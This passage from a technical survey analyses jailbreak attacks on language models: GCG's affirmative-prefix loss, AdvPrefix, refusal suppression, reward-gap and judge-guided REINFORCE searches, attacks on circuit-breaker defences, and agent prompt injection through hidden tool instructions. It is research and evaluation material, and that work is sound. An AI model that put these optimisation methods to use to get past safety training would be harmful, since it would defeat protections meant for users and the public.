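It is less clear how far newer models share the weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) states that the safety training of current models is known to be shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 results for this. It also presents a defence in which the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. An attacker would presumably have to target that decision instead of a phrase like "Sure, here is".

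### Two prompts that the proxy ranks wrongly

To see why this proxy can rank prompts wrongly, as in the earlier limerick example, let *q* be the share of replies with the chosen opening that turn out to be harmful, and *r* the probability of a harmful reply that opens some other way. Then:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opening}) \times q + r$$

The affirmative-prefix loss depends only on *P*(opening). The table applies the formula to two new prompts, again with invented numbers.

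| | P(opening) | q | r | P(limerick) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Prompt B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.30 |

The loss is again lower for the worse prompt, A. B would be better, by 0.07 to 0.03, even if every limerick had to start with the chosen opening.

The ranking is safe if *q* is about the same for every prompt and *r* is close to zero. This may roughly hold for a model with very shallow training, which nearly always complies once it has started. It fails if the model often recovers after the opening, because a search can then find prompts that raise *P*(opening) but have a tiny *q*.

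### What the replies contained

Zhu and colleagues' 800 hand-labelled responses also show how often low loss goes with real success. The responses came from GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, using 50 requests from AdvBench. These are open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start. In an incomplete response, it gives the opening and then stops or adds only a disclaimer. In an unfaithful response, it continues at length but does something other than what was asked, such as moving the subject into a video game or turning it into a joke.

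About 90% of attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused directly. It began as the attack demanded, then gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers of newer models may have trained them to recover from such openings.

They also compared attacks by their final loss. Attacks with lower loss produced fewer direct refusals, as expected from the proxy. But incomplete and unfaithful responses became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

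A better search would not have fixed this. Zhu and colleagues showed this by prefilling the affirmative prefix, which is equivalent to a search that reaches a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Because prefilling sets *P*(opening) to 1, this success rate is an estimate of *q*, and *q* was low. The estimate is imperfect because *q* can differ after an optimised prompt.

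This result may differ from the 42% that Qi and colleagues got from prefilling five tokens because the openings were different. Qi and colleagues used the first tokens of actual harmful answers, while Zhu and colleagues used a generic phrase followed by the request. The two teams also used different judges and requests. An opening may predict harm better if it comes from a real harmful answer, and Zhu and colleagues' own solution uses openings of this kind.

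They also tested whether the standard opening is overconstrained. Llama-3 rarely starts a reply with "Sure" but often starts with "Here", so they dropped the "Sure" and ran GCG again, which gave a lower final loss. They report higher success rates in the text, but the caption to their plot describes the rates as the same or slightly better. The test shows that the old opening was harder to produce, but not that this alone prevented many successes. Part of the drop in loss may also come from the target being shorter.

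### Choosing openings for each model

Zhu and colleagues' method, AdvPrefix, keeps the form of the proxy but changes the opening. It collects candidate openings from *uncensored* models, which other developers have modified so that they rarely refuse. It then looks for openings that the target model usually continues with a harmful response, which makes the proxy less misspecified. The openings should also be fairly likely before the search begins, which makes the proxy less overconstrained.

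To test the first condition, the method prefills each candidate, samples 25 continuations and has a judge score them. For the second, it computes the candidate's probability given the initial prompt θ<sub>0</sub>. It then ranks the candidates by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(y) = 20 \log(\text{success rate when prefilled}) + \log p(y \mid \theta_0)$$

The weight of 20 strongly favours the first condition. An opening with twice the prefilled success rate of another scores higher even if it starts out up to a million times less likely, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. This weighting makes sense if the search is good at raising an opening's probability but can do little to change what follows it.

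The method can also target several openings at once, by minimising the negative logarithm of their total probability:

$$\min_{\theta} \; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_p} p(y \mid \theta)$$

This objective has the same form as the oracle objective but replaces the set of all harmful responses with a short list of openings, 𝒴<sub>p</sub>. Zhu and colleagues used four openings. The table gives their results for GCG with a 40-token suffix, as percentages of attacks.

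| Target model | Opening | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Standard | 26.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-2 | Four selected | 37.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3 | Standard | 16.4 | 37.3 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3 | Four selected | 70.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Standard | 16.5 | 48.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | Four selected | 61.0 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 25.3 |
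| Gemma-2 | Standard | 9.5 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2 | Four selected | 53.3 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 32.7 |

On Llama-3, success rose by about 54 points. Direct refusals fell by 23 points, and incomplete and unfaithful responses together fell by 30, so both faults of the old proxy mattered. On Gemma-2, refusals didn't change, and the whole gain came from better continuations. Most of the improvement came from choosing a better opening rather than using several. A single selected opening reached 69.7% success on Llama-3, although the other three added 7.5 points on Llama-3.1.

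In a second experiment, GCG wrote the whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. With a selected opening, success on Llama-3 rose from 14.1% to 79.5%. With the standard opening, writing the whole prompt gave worse results than adding a suffix on two of the models. Direct refusals by Gemma-2 fell to 0.7%, but 82% of its responses were unfaithful and success fell to 7.4%. When the prompt no longer has to include the request, the search can find prompts that produce the opening but have little to do with the request's subject.

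The judge that scored these attacks had also helped to select the openings, so some of the gain could come from openings that its errors favor. That can't explain most of the gain on Llama-3, where the smallest increase under any of three other judges was from 38% to 82%. The gains vary between models, and in the whole-prompt experiment success on Llama-3.1 rose only from 47% to 59%. Zhu and colleagues also note that no model gave materially harmful information that was not already available online.

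The method moves some of the demanding work to before the search. It requires sampling and judging many continuations for every request and target model, though the openings can be reused in later attacks. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) objects that the list of openings stays fixed once the search begins, while the replies the search can reach change as the prompt changes. It selects new targets during the search, scoring candidates for harmfulness, relevance and usefulness, among other things.

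### When the first token is still a refusal

A prompt can also fail before the opening appears. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) examined GCG suffixes that had a low loss but still drew refusals from Llama-2. The loss was much higher on the first token than on the others, but averaging over the whole opening hid this.

A ten-token opening that begins with "Sure" has an average loss of 0.40 if the first token has a probability of 0.02 and the other nine have 0.99 each. The average loss is the same if every token has a probability of 0.67. In the first case, the model almost always starts with something else, probably a refusal. In the second, it starts with "Sure" about two-thirds of the time, and may still comply if it later departs from the exact wording.

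GCG normally returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun instead tried every candidate from the search, which raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 20% to 77% on a set of 30 requests. The requests they broke had an average of about 12,000 successful suffixes each. The comparison favors their method because it allows an enormous number of attempts per request, while GCG gets one. But it shows that GCG discarded many working suffixes by selecting for the lowest loss.

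Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, found the same problem by sampling 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a GCG run. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest success rate. They propose weighting early tokens more heavily, with weights that fall from 1 at the start of the opening to 0.5 at the end. Their printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight. Taken literally, this would have no effect on the search, because the logarithm turns the weights into the same added constant for every suffix. To work as they describe, the weights must multiply the log probabilities.

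### Making refusals less likely

Zhou and colleagues also add a second term to the loss, which penalises refusals. They reason that harmful answers vary widely but refusals use a small set of phrases, which makes refusals an easier target. The combined loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The loss for each refusal token is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. This approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely, so reducing its probability further barely lowers the loss. Reversing the sign of the usual loss for refusal phrases would not work well, because the search could lower it without limit by making one phrase ever less likely, and this term would far outweigh the other.

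The combined loss clearly beat GCG's on Llama-2, while both reached nearly 100% success on weaker models. The improvement may not carry over reliably between models, since *ECHO* reports that this attack succeeded 54% of the time on Llama-2-7B but 18% on Llama-2-13B.

Suppressing refusals reduces only one type of failure, since a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be incomplete or unfaithful. Suppression can also inflate the measured success rate if the tester counts success by looking for the same phrases, because the search then optimises the test directly. Zhou and colleagues checked their results with a separate classifier for this reason. *TAO-Attack* (2026) addresses the remaining failures with a second stage, which begins once the opening appears and uses a loss that penalises continuations that only look harmful, such as those that end in a safety disclaimer.

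### The reward gap

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, compare the target model with a reference model, ideally the same model before safety training. Their attack is called ReMiss. It uses a standard result about fine-tuning. If training maximises a reward *r* while penalising departures from the reference model, the trained model π is:

$$\pi(y \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \theta)\, \exp\!\big(r(\theta, y)/\beta\big)$$

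Here β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the reward for a response is proportional to log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The *reward gap* between a harmless response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a harmful one *y*<sup>−</sup> is therefore, up to a constant factor:

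$$\Delta(\theta) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid \theta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid \theta)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid \theta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid \theta)}$$

Suppose safety training made a stock refusal 10,000 times more likely and the limerick opening 10,000 times less likely. The reward gap is then about 18.4. A suffix that restores both to their reference-model probabilities reduces the gap to zero, even if the limerick opening is still improbable. The reward gap therefore measures how much of the effect of safety training remains, whereas the affirmative-prefix loss measures how likely the opening is.

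Xie and colleagues tested how well the reward gap and the affirmative-style loss separated successful from failed attacks on Vicuna-13B. Given a random success and a random failure, the reward gap ranked the two correctly 97% of the time and the loss 82%. Many prompts with a very low loss still failed. But by default, a reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, and the harmless response in their formula is the target's own reply to the plain request, usually a refusal. This gave the reward gap an advantage on the test, so the result doesn't show that it predicts useful harmful answers as well as it predicts the absence of a refusal.

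ReMiss was the more successful attack on most of the older open models tested. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 94% of test requests to Vicuna-13B and 11% of those to Llama-2, compared with 81% and 2% for GCG. On Llama-2 the gap stayed above zero for every prompt, including the successful ones, so a positive gap does not mean an attack has failed.

The method needs the target's token probabilities and a suitable reference model. Without the reference, success on Llama-2 dropped to zero. A much smaller model, TinyLlama, worked as well as the proper reference with ten attempts per request, but never succeeded with only one. ReMiss still uses AdvBench's fixed target responses as *y*<sup>−</sup>, so it corrects how the search scores an opening but doesn't check what comes after it.

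### Doing without a chosen opening

Other researchers drop the chosen opening. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) argues that any fixed string confines the search to a narrow part of the possible unsafe outputs, and replaces it with an objective that accepts any unsafe output. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose, as a proof of concept, a loss that makes the first token as unpredictable as possible. If a model nearly always starts with "I cannot", spreading the probability over many first tokens makes other replies more likely, and the tester then samples repeatedly to find a harmful one.

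Their main experiments suggest why sampling helps. Across several attacks and four open models, they found that many common ways of optimising a prompt had little effect on how harmful the outputs were. Moving some of the compute from optimisation to repeated sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points. In terms of the earlier formula, a search on the opening can raise *P*(opening) without changing *q*, and further optimisation then helps less than sampling another output.

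### When to use this proxy

The probability of an opening is the natural proxy when a tester wants to know whether a prompt can force those exact words. For harmful content, it makes sense if the tester can read the target's token probabilities and the target usually continues from the opening. The tester can check the second condition before searching by prefilling the opening and reading the replies. With 25 replies to each of 50 requests, the tester has 1,250 replies to judge, while GCG evaluates 256,000 candidates for a single suffix. If most of the replies stop short or change the subject, the tester should change the opening before starting the search.

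The proxy is also useful early in a search, when a judge would score almost every reply as zero. The tester can then judge replies to many of the resulting candidates, not only the one with the lowest loss. A tester with enough compute to sample and judge replies throughout the search has less reason to rely on an opening, which did much worse than a score for the whole response in *ECHO*'s comparison.

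The right change depends on how the search fails. If the loss stays high, the opening is probably unnatural for the target model, and the tester can look at how the model begins its answers to harmless requests. If the average loss is low but the model still refuses, the first token is the likely cause, and the tester should check its loss separately. If the opening appears but the rest of the reply is harmless, the proxy is misspecified, and a longer search will mostly produce more such replies. If harmful replies begin in other ways, the search may be discarding good prompts, and those replies supply better openings to aim for.

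## A judge's score of the whole response as the proxy

The probability of a response's opening doesn't measure the rest of the response. A tester can instead let the target model answer, have a judge score the full response, and search for prompts that raise the score. This proxy is much closer to the true objective, but the score doesn't show which tokens of the prompt to change. Geisler and colleagues solve this problem with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992.

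### From scores to a search direction

Their objective is the judge's average score over the target's responses. For a prompt θ, call it *J*(θ), with *s*(*y*) as the score of response *y*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid \theta)\, s(y)$$

The search needs the gradient of *J*. Only the probabilities depend on the prompt, so the gradient is:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y s(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid \theta)$$

Like *J* itself, this sum has too many terms to compute. But the gradient of log *p* is ∇*p*/*p*, so ∇*p* equals *p* ∇log *p*. Putting that into the sum gives:

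$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y \mid \theta)\, s(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[\, s(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \theta)\,\big]$$

The gradient is now an average over the target model's own responses, and the tester can estimate it from a few samples. The tester uses only the judge's score, so they need the target's token probabilities but not the judge's weights or gradients.

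With few samples, this estimate is very noisy. Scores are never negative, so the update pushes up the likelihood of every sampled response with a score above zero, including poor ones. Subtracting a constant *b* from every score reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \theta)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p(y \mid \theta) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

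For each response, Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the others. With *K* samples, the weight of response *i* and the resulting loss are:

$$w_i = s(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(y_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log p(y_i \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a judge scores four responses by how close they come to a limerick:

| Response | Score | Average of the others | Weight |
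|---|---|---|---|
| A limerick | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A sonnet | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| A refusal | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Two lines of a limerick, then an apology | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

Lowering the loss makes the limerick more likely and the other three less likely, with the strongest push against the refusal. A prompt change that doubled the likelihood of all four would leave the loss unchanged, because the weights add up to zero.

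The method fits into GCG with few changes. At each step, the program collects responses to the current prompt and computes their weights. It uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist token swaps, then keeps the swap with the lowest loss while holding the responses and weights fixed.

The affirmative-prefix loss is the special case in which the only "sample" is the affirmative prefix *y*\*, with a score of 1 and nothing subtracted. The loss is then −log *p*(*y*\* | θ). This is a biased estimate of *J* because responses sampled from the model would almost never begin with *y*\* at the start of the search, and the score of one that did would depend on the rest of the response.

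The weights also fail when every response gets the same score, because they are all zero and give the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore include an imaginary extra response with a score of 0.1 in the average. Four refusals then get a weight of −0.025 each, which pushes the search away from all of them, and four responses with perfect scores get 0.225 each.

### How expected harm relates to the likelihood of a target

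Searches for a chosen response and searches for a high average score look like different methods. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, prove an identity that connects them. They define a new distribution over responses, here called ρ, which multiplies each response's probability by its score:

$$\rho(y \mid \theta) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, s(y)}{J(\theta)}$$

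Dividing by *J* makes the values add up to 1. The proof takes one line, starting from the gradient of a logarithm and using the REINFORCE formula for ∇*J*:

$$\nabla \log J = \frac{\nabla J}{J} = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, s(y)}{J(\theta)}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

This holds if *J* is above zero and the score doesn't depend directly on the attack prompt. Raising expected harm is then locally the same as raising the likelihood of target responses, provided the targets come from ρ.

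Suppose a model writes a sonnet with probability 0.90 (score 0), a clean limerick with probability 0.09 (score 0.5) and a rude limerick with probability 0.01 (score 1). *J* is 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055, so ρ gives the clean limerick 82% of the weight and the rude one 18%. The rude limerick has the higher score, but the search should mostly target the clean one because the model is nine times as likely to write it. AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues' method, makes a similar trade-off by favoring openings that are both productive and fairly likely.

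A gradient describes only very small changes, while a token swap is a jump. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms, extends the idea to any new prompt θ′:

$$\log \frac{J(\theta')}{J(\theta)} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid \theta)}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta')}{p(y \mid \theta)}\right]$$

If a swap doubles the probability of the clean limerick and leaves that of the rude one unchanged, the inequality guarantees that *J* grows by a factor of at least 2<sup>0.82</sup>, or 1.76. The actual factor is 0.10/0.055, or 1.82. Using a single fixed target gives no such guarantee, because a swap can make that response more likely while making all the other harmful ones less likely.

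The identity alone doesn't make the search easier, because drawing a response from ρ requires first finding harmful responses, which may be one in a million at the start of a search. Xu and colleagues present ρ as a way around this early stage, but their algorithm, OPUR, doesn't sample from ρ. OPUR attacks agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. It takes the agent's own responses, inserts a fixed target such as a tool's name at promising places, and looks for a suffix that makes the inserted text likely.

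OPUR had the highest average success on three agent benchmarks, apart from one tie, but this is weak evidence for the theory behind it. When the goal is to make an agent call one particular tool, the likelihood of that tool's name is already a good proxy. Much of the gain also came from averaging over several responses per step. On a shopping benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, OPUR succeeded on 27% of tasks with three responses per step and 5% with one, compared with 8% for the rival method UDora.

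### Choosing the four responses

Random sampling would be the textbook way to use REINFORCE, but it would mostly produce refusals, so Geisler and colleagues draw only one response per step at random. The full set is:

- a seed, normally the affirmative prefix, which the model continues up to 128 tokens
- one random response
- the greedy response, which takes the most likely token at every position
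- the most likely harmful response found so far, once there is one

The score is based on how likely the judge is to answer "yes" when asked whether the response is harmful, relative to its most likely other answer. The score is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gives the search little guidance. To provide more guidance, the GCG version also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response.

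The seed's score is at least 0.5 whatever the judge decides. Early in a run, the seed might therefore score 0.5 while the random and greedy responses score 0, giving weights of about 0.47, −0.20 and −0.20. At this stage, the method is largely the old prefix attack with a penalty on the model's current refusals.

The attack then moves away from the prefix. In one run on Llama 3, chosen at random for illustration, the random response was harmful at step 7 and joined the set as a target. The greedy response became harmful at step 17. After that, the affirmative prefix became less likely again, although the attack was working. The prefix had served as a starting point, and if the search had only maximised its probability, the later steps would have counted as failures.

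These choices bias the estimate, and Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is not strictly consistent. Four hand-picked responses only roughly approximate the true average score.

### Results by model

Geisler and colleagues tested the new loss with GCG and with PGD (projected gradient descent). PGD lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens, adjusts all the blends at once and then rounds them to real tokens. The table shows success on 200 HarmBench requests, with one attempt each. A HarmBench judge scored only the greedy response.

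| Target model | GCG, prefix | GCG, judge's score | PGD, prefix | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new loss did better in all ten comparisons, though by only five points for PGD on Llama 2. Some of the successful responses began with a refusal but then answered, which a search for an affirmative opening would have penalised.

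In the comparison, both versions run for the same number of steps, but steps with the judge's score take longer. On one GPU, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds, while a step with the new loss took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds. Most of the extra time goes into computing the likelihood of long responses for 512 candidate prompts. Geisler and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks by running time on 50 requests and let ordinary GCG run for ten times as many steps. On Llama 3, the new loss still did better at most time limits.

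They then added the responses one at a time, using GCG on Llama 3:

| Responses in the loss | Success |
|---|---|
| Affirmative prefix only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| Plus a random response | 36% |
| Plus an extension of the prefix to 128 tokens | 34% |
| Plus the most likely harmful response so far | 56% |
| Plus the greedy response | 73% |

The ablations used 50 requests, so differences of a few points are noise. The random response, the only one that follows the theory exactly, made no visible difference. Nearly all the gain came from reusing harmful responses and tracking the greedy one. The final test also counts only the greedy response, so the result in the last row may partly reflect a loss that matches the test. A prompt whose most likely response is harmful can still produce refusals when the software samples at random.

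Another ablation separated the loss's two uses, proposing token swaps and selecting among them. When the judge-based loss was used for selection, random swaps clearly beat ordinary GCG, and swaps proposed using the affirmative prefix's gradient also worked well. So the judge-based loss seems to help mainly by improving selection, and the gradient matters less.

A better opening can achieve much of the same gain. GCG reached 70% on Llama 3 using AdvPrefix's openings and no judge during the search, almost as much as the 73% from the new loss. Combining these openings with the new loss gave 81%.

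### The circuit-breaker result

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, so that the response falls apart. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence:

| Seed | Prefix likelihood | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard affirmative prefix | 2% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix opening | 14% | 48% |
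| Response from an earlier successful attack | – | 50%, on a subset of requests |

Their abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the two figures differ in more than the objective. The 50% figure used the most harmful responses from successful attacks on the undefended model as seeds, and covers only requests where those attacks had worked. If that subset is the 73% of requests where attacks succeeded in the main experiment, 50% of it is about 37% of all requests, counting the rest as failures. With the same seed and requests, the rise was from 2% to 23%.

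The row for AdvPrefix, which has no such restriction, suggests that the headline is still roughly right about how weak the defence is. The attack used openings selected for the undefended model and succeeded on 48% of requests. A developer who had tested the defence only with the standard prefix would have measured a 2% success rate. But Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often begins to stutter late in its responses, so some of the successes may be less useful than the judge's "yes" suggests.

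### One judge in two roles

In the GCG experiments, the same judge scored responses during the search and gave the final verdict. A search that optimises a judge's score can find responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful (*judge exploitation*), and a final check by the same judge won't catch them.

The PGD experiments allow a partial check, because a smaller HarmBench judge guided the search and a larger one made the final classification. For responses cut off at 128 tokens, the success rate on Gemma 1.1 2B was 96% under the guiding judge and 70% under the final judge. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 13 points higher under the guiding judge. The gap was only 3 points when the objective was the affirmative prefix. Optimising against a judge therefore seems to have inflated that judge's figures considerably.

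Some of the improvement also disappeared under the second judge. On Llama 3, the second judge scored the judge-guided attack below the prefix attack at 128 tokens (48% against 55%) but above it at 512 tokens (69% against 57%). The two judges come from the same benchmark, so they may share errors that comparing them can't reveal.

Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random selection of successful responses. But one successful response from Gemma is a guide to downloading files that begins with a warning to avoid copyrighted or illegal content.

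Agent benchmarks provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge of harm, because the attack succeeds only if the agent takes a specified action. Xu and colleagues reran the REINFORCE version of GCG on InjecAgent, where hidden instructions try to make an agent call the attacker's tool. With Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 47% of tasks, compared with 30% for ordinary GCG. With Ministral 8B, the rates were 38% and 31%. On their shopping benchmark, both methods succeeded 7% of the time with Ministral. They also report a gain from 38% to 51% on AgentHarm with Llama 3.1, but the paper gives the same figures in every category for a setting of UDora, so one row may have been copied by mistake. The REINFORCE loss seems to bring a real improvement, but a less reliable one than the HarmBench table suggests.

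### Letting the judge design the target

If the tester also has the judge's weights, they can use the judge's gradient to find changes that make a response more harmful. *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *NonTextual Target Attack*) uses this gradient in a two-stage search.

The first stage starts from the target's current response, usually a refusal. It represents the response as a table of numbers, with one value for each possible token at each position, and adjusts those numbers using the judge's gradient until the judge marks the result unsafe. A penalty for changing the meaning too much is meant to keep the result close to something the target model could produce. The second stage adjusts the prompt to bring the target's output closer to this altered response. The program repeats both stages up to 100 times and makes a new target response each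 time.

The judge and the target model divide text into tokens differently. For example, "crazy" is one token for the judge and two for Llama 3. The program therefore uses a conversion table between the two vocabularies to carry the judge's changes over.

Huang and colleagues prove that solving both stages perfectly would also maximise the judge's score if prompts and responses could vary continuously. The proof assumes that the first stage is limited to responses the target can produce. The penalty on meaning doesn't guarantee this, and the first stage doesn't directly account for likelihood. In the limerick example, it would favour the rude limerick because it scores higher, while the identity above puts most of the weight on the clean one.

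The search used one judge, GPTFuzzer, and a second, the HarmBench classifier, checked the results. The averages below cover six open models, with 100 requests from each benchmark and a limit of 100 steps for attacks that optimise prompts with gradients. COLD-Attack is another gradient attack with a fixed target, and PAP uses a language model to make requests more persuasive.

| Attack | AdvBench, search judge | AdvBench, outside judge | HarmBench, search judge | HarmBench, outside judge |
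|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 81% | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| COLD-Attack | 53% | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| PAP | 25% | 64% | 18% | 63% |

The untargeted attack was far ahead when scored by the search's own judge, but it did no better than PAP, which uses no gradients, when scored by the outside judge. It still beat COLD-Attack on the outside judge's scores, so dropping the fixed target may well have helped. However, the paper's headline success rate of over 80% depends on the judge whose score the search was optimising.

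An experiment that replaced the search judge supports the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues guided the search with Llama Guard 3 instead, GPTFuzzer's success rate on AdvBench fell by 24 points for Llama 3.1 and 36 for Llama 3, but the rate measured by the outside judge fell by only 8 and 7 points.

### Refining prompts with text and scores alone

With black-box access, the search can't compute the likelihood of a response, but it can still score the response itself. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, which uses such a score, in 2023. A second language model, the attacker, writes a prompt and sends it to the target. A judge scores the response, and the attacker uses its previous prompt, the response and the score to write a better prompt. In the limerick example, the attacker might follow a low-scoring sonnet with a prompt that requests five lines more clearly.

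Mehrotra and colleagues' TAP, from the same year, turns this loop into a tree search. The attacker writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator removes the off-topic ones before any are sent to the target. A judge scores the target's responses to the rest, and the attacker varies only the highest-scoring prompts in the next round.

Unlike Best-of-N, both methods use feedback from failed attempts. But they depend on how well the attacker model interprets that feedback, and its own safety training may make it refuse to help. *ECHO* classifies both methods as still using the older proxy, a fixed affirmative target, alongside the judge.

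### Changing only the score

*ECHO*, from October 2026, describes a black-box search with no attacker model. The search makes small edits to the wording of a request and keeps the prompts whose responses score highest on HarmSig, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. HarmSig was trained on 29,744 responses to jailbreaks, each labelled with the average harm score given by three larger models. It predicts a score between 0 and 1, so it can rank two nearly successful attempts that a yes-or-no judge would score the same.

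HarmSig's ranking of 4,460 responses held back from training had a correlation of 0.85 with the larger models' ranking. About one in six of the responses it scored above 0.5 had labels below 0.5. HarmSig takes only the response as input, so it can't check whether the response answers the request. The search partly makes up for this by rejecting edits that remove the request's key words.

The paper's most useful experiment is the comparison described earlier, which changed only the score. These are the figures for the 100 requests to Llama 2 7B:

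| Score guiding the search | HarmBench success | Mean StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 1% | 0.06 |
| Share of the request's words in the response | 2% | 0.10 |
| Probability of the affirmative prefix | 8% | 0.25 |
| HarmSig | 59% | 0.79 |

### Was the comparison fair?

The search chooses between several kinds of edit, and the researchers had tuned the frequency of each kind to maximise HarmSig's score. The search then used the same settings with the prefix score. A fair test would have required tuning the search separately for each score.

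Another experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. Without the tuned settings and two other improvements, the search guided by HarmSig still succeeded on 48% of requests, 11 points less than with all three. If tuning had added 11 points to the search guided by the prefix, its success rate would have risen from 8% to 19%, still far below 48%. Chance variation isn't negligible, since a repeat of the full HarmSig search on the same requests succeeded on 67% instead of 59%, but it can't explain the gap either.

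The prefix score was also a weak version of the usual proxy. It measured only the words "Sure, here is", while Zou and colleagues' opening repeats the request so that the response stays on the subject.

A more serious problem is that HarmSig was used both to guide the search and to select the final response from those it had already scored. The search can try up to 1,000 prompts per request, so this selection is valuable in itself. Selection by prefix score used no information about the response. Liao and Sun's GCG results show how much that can matter, since many successful suffixes did not have the lowest loss. A better control would use the prefix score to guide the search and HarmSig to select the final response. Without it, the experiment shows that scoring full responses works much better overall, but not how much of the gain comes from better guidance.

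### Human checks and transfer

Two people checked 200 of the attack's responses without seeing the automatic scores. On Qwen2.5 7B, they counted 78% and 80% as successful, compared with 80% for the HarmBench judge. On Llama 2 13B, they counted 63% and 65%, compared with 62% for the judge. They agreed with each other on 95% of responses. This is good evidence that the search was not simply exploiting errors in HarmSig. But they did not check any responses from Llama 2 7B, the model used to compare the scores, or from the search guided by the prefix.

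When the attack submitted one response per request, it succeeded on 53% to 72% of AdvBench requests across five open models. The paper also reports higher rates of 75% to 89%, where a request counts as broken if any of 25 saved responses succeeds. The single-response rates are fairer to compare with other attacks, and by that measure a simpler method, FlipAttack, did better on Gemma 3 12B (65% against 53%).

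Success also varied with the type of harm. On HarmBench requests, the single-response rate was 73% to 90% for cybercrime but 16% to 53% for harassment. The paper attributes this to HarmSig rewarding detailed instructions, while harassment tends to be short and depends on context. If so, a low success rate for harassment may reflect what HarmSig rewards as much as the target's safety.

The researchers also sent prompts found on Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, without adapting them. By the HarmBench judge, the best prompt for each request never worked, and trying all 25 succeeded on 10 of 100 requests. StrongREJECT gave the best of the 25 responses a much higher average score of 0.56, so the measured transfer depends heavily on the judge. The experiment also gives little evidence of how GPT-5.4 would withstand a direct search, which the researchers did not attempt. On Llama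 2 7B, the search needed an average of 877 queries per request.

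## Training an attacker model on a proxy reward

The searches described so far mostly start from scratch for each request. A tester can instead train a second language model, the *attacker model*, to write the prompts. PAIR and TAP also use a second model, but they leave its weights unchanged. Training updates them, so what the attacker learns from one request carries over to others. The proxy is still a judge's score of the target's replies. It now serves as the attacker's *reward*, the quantity that training is meant to increase.

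### The first trained attackers

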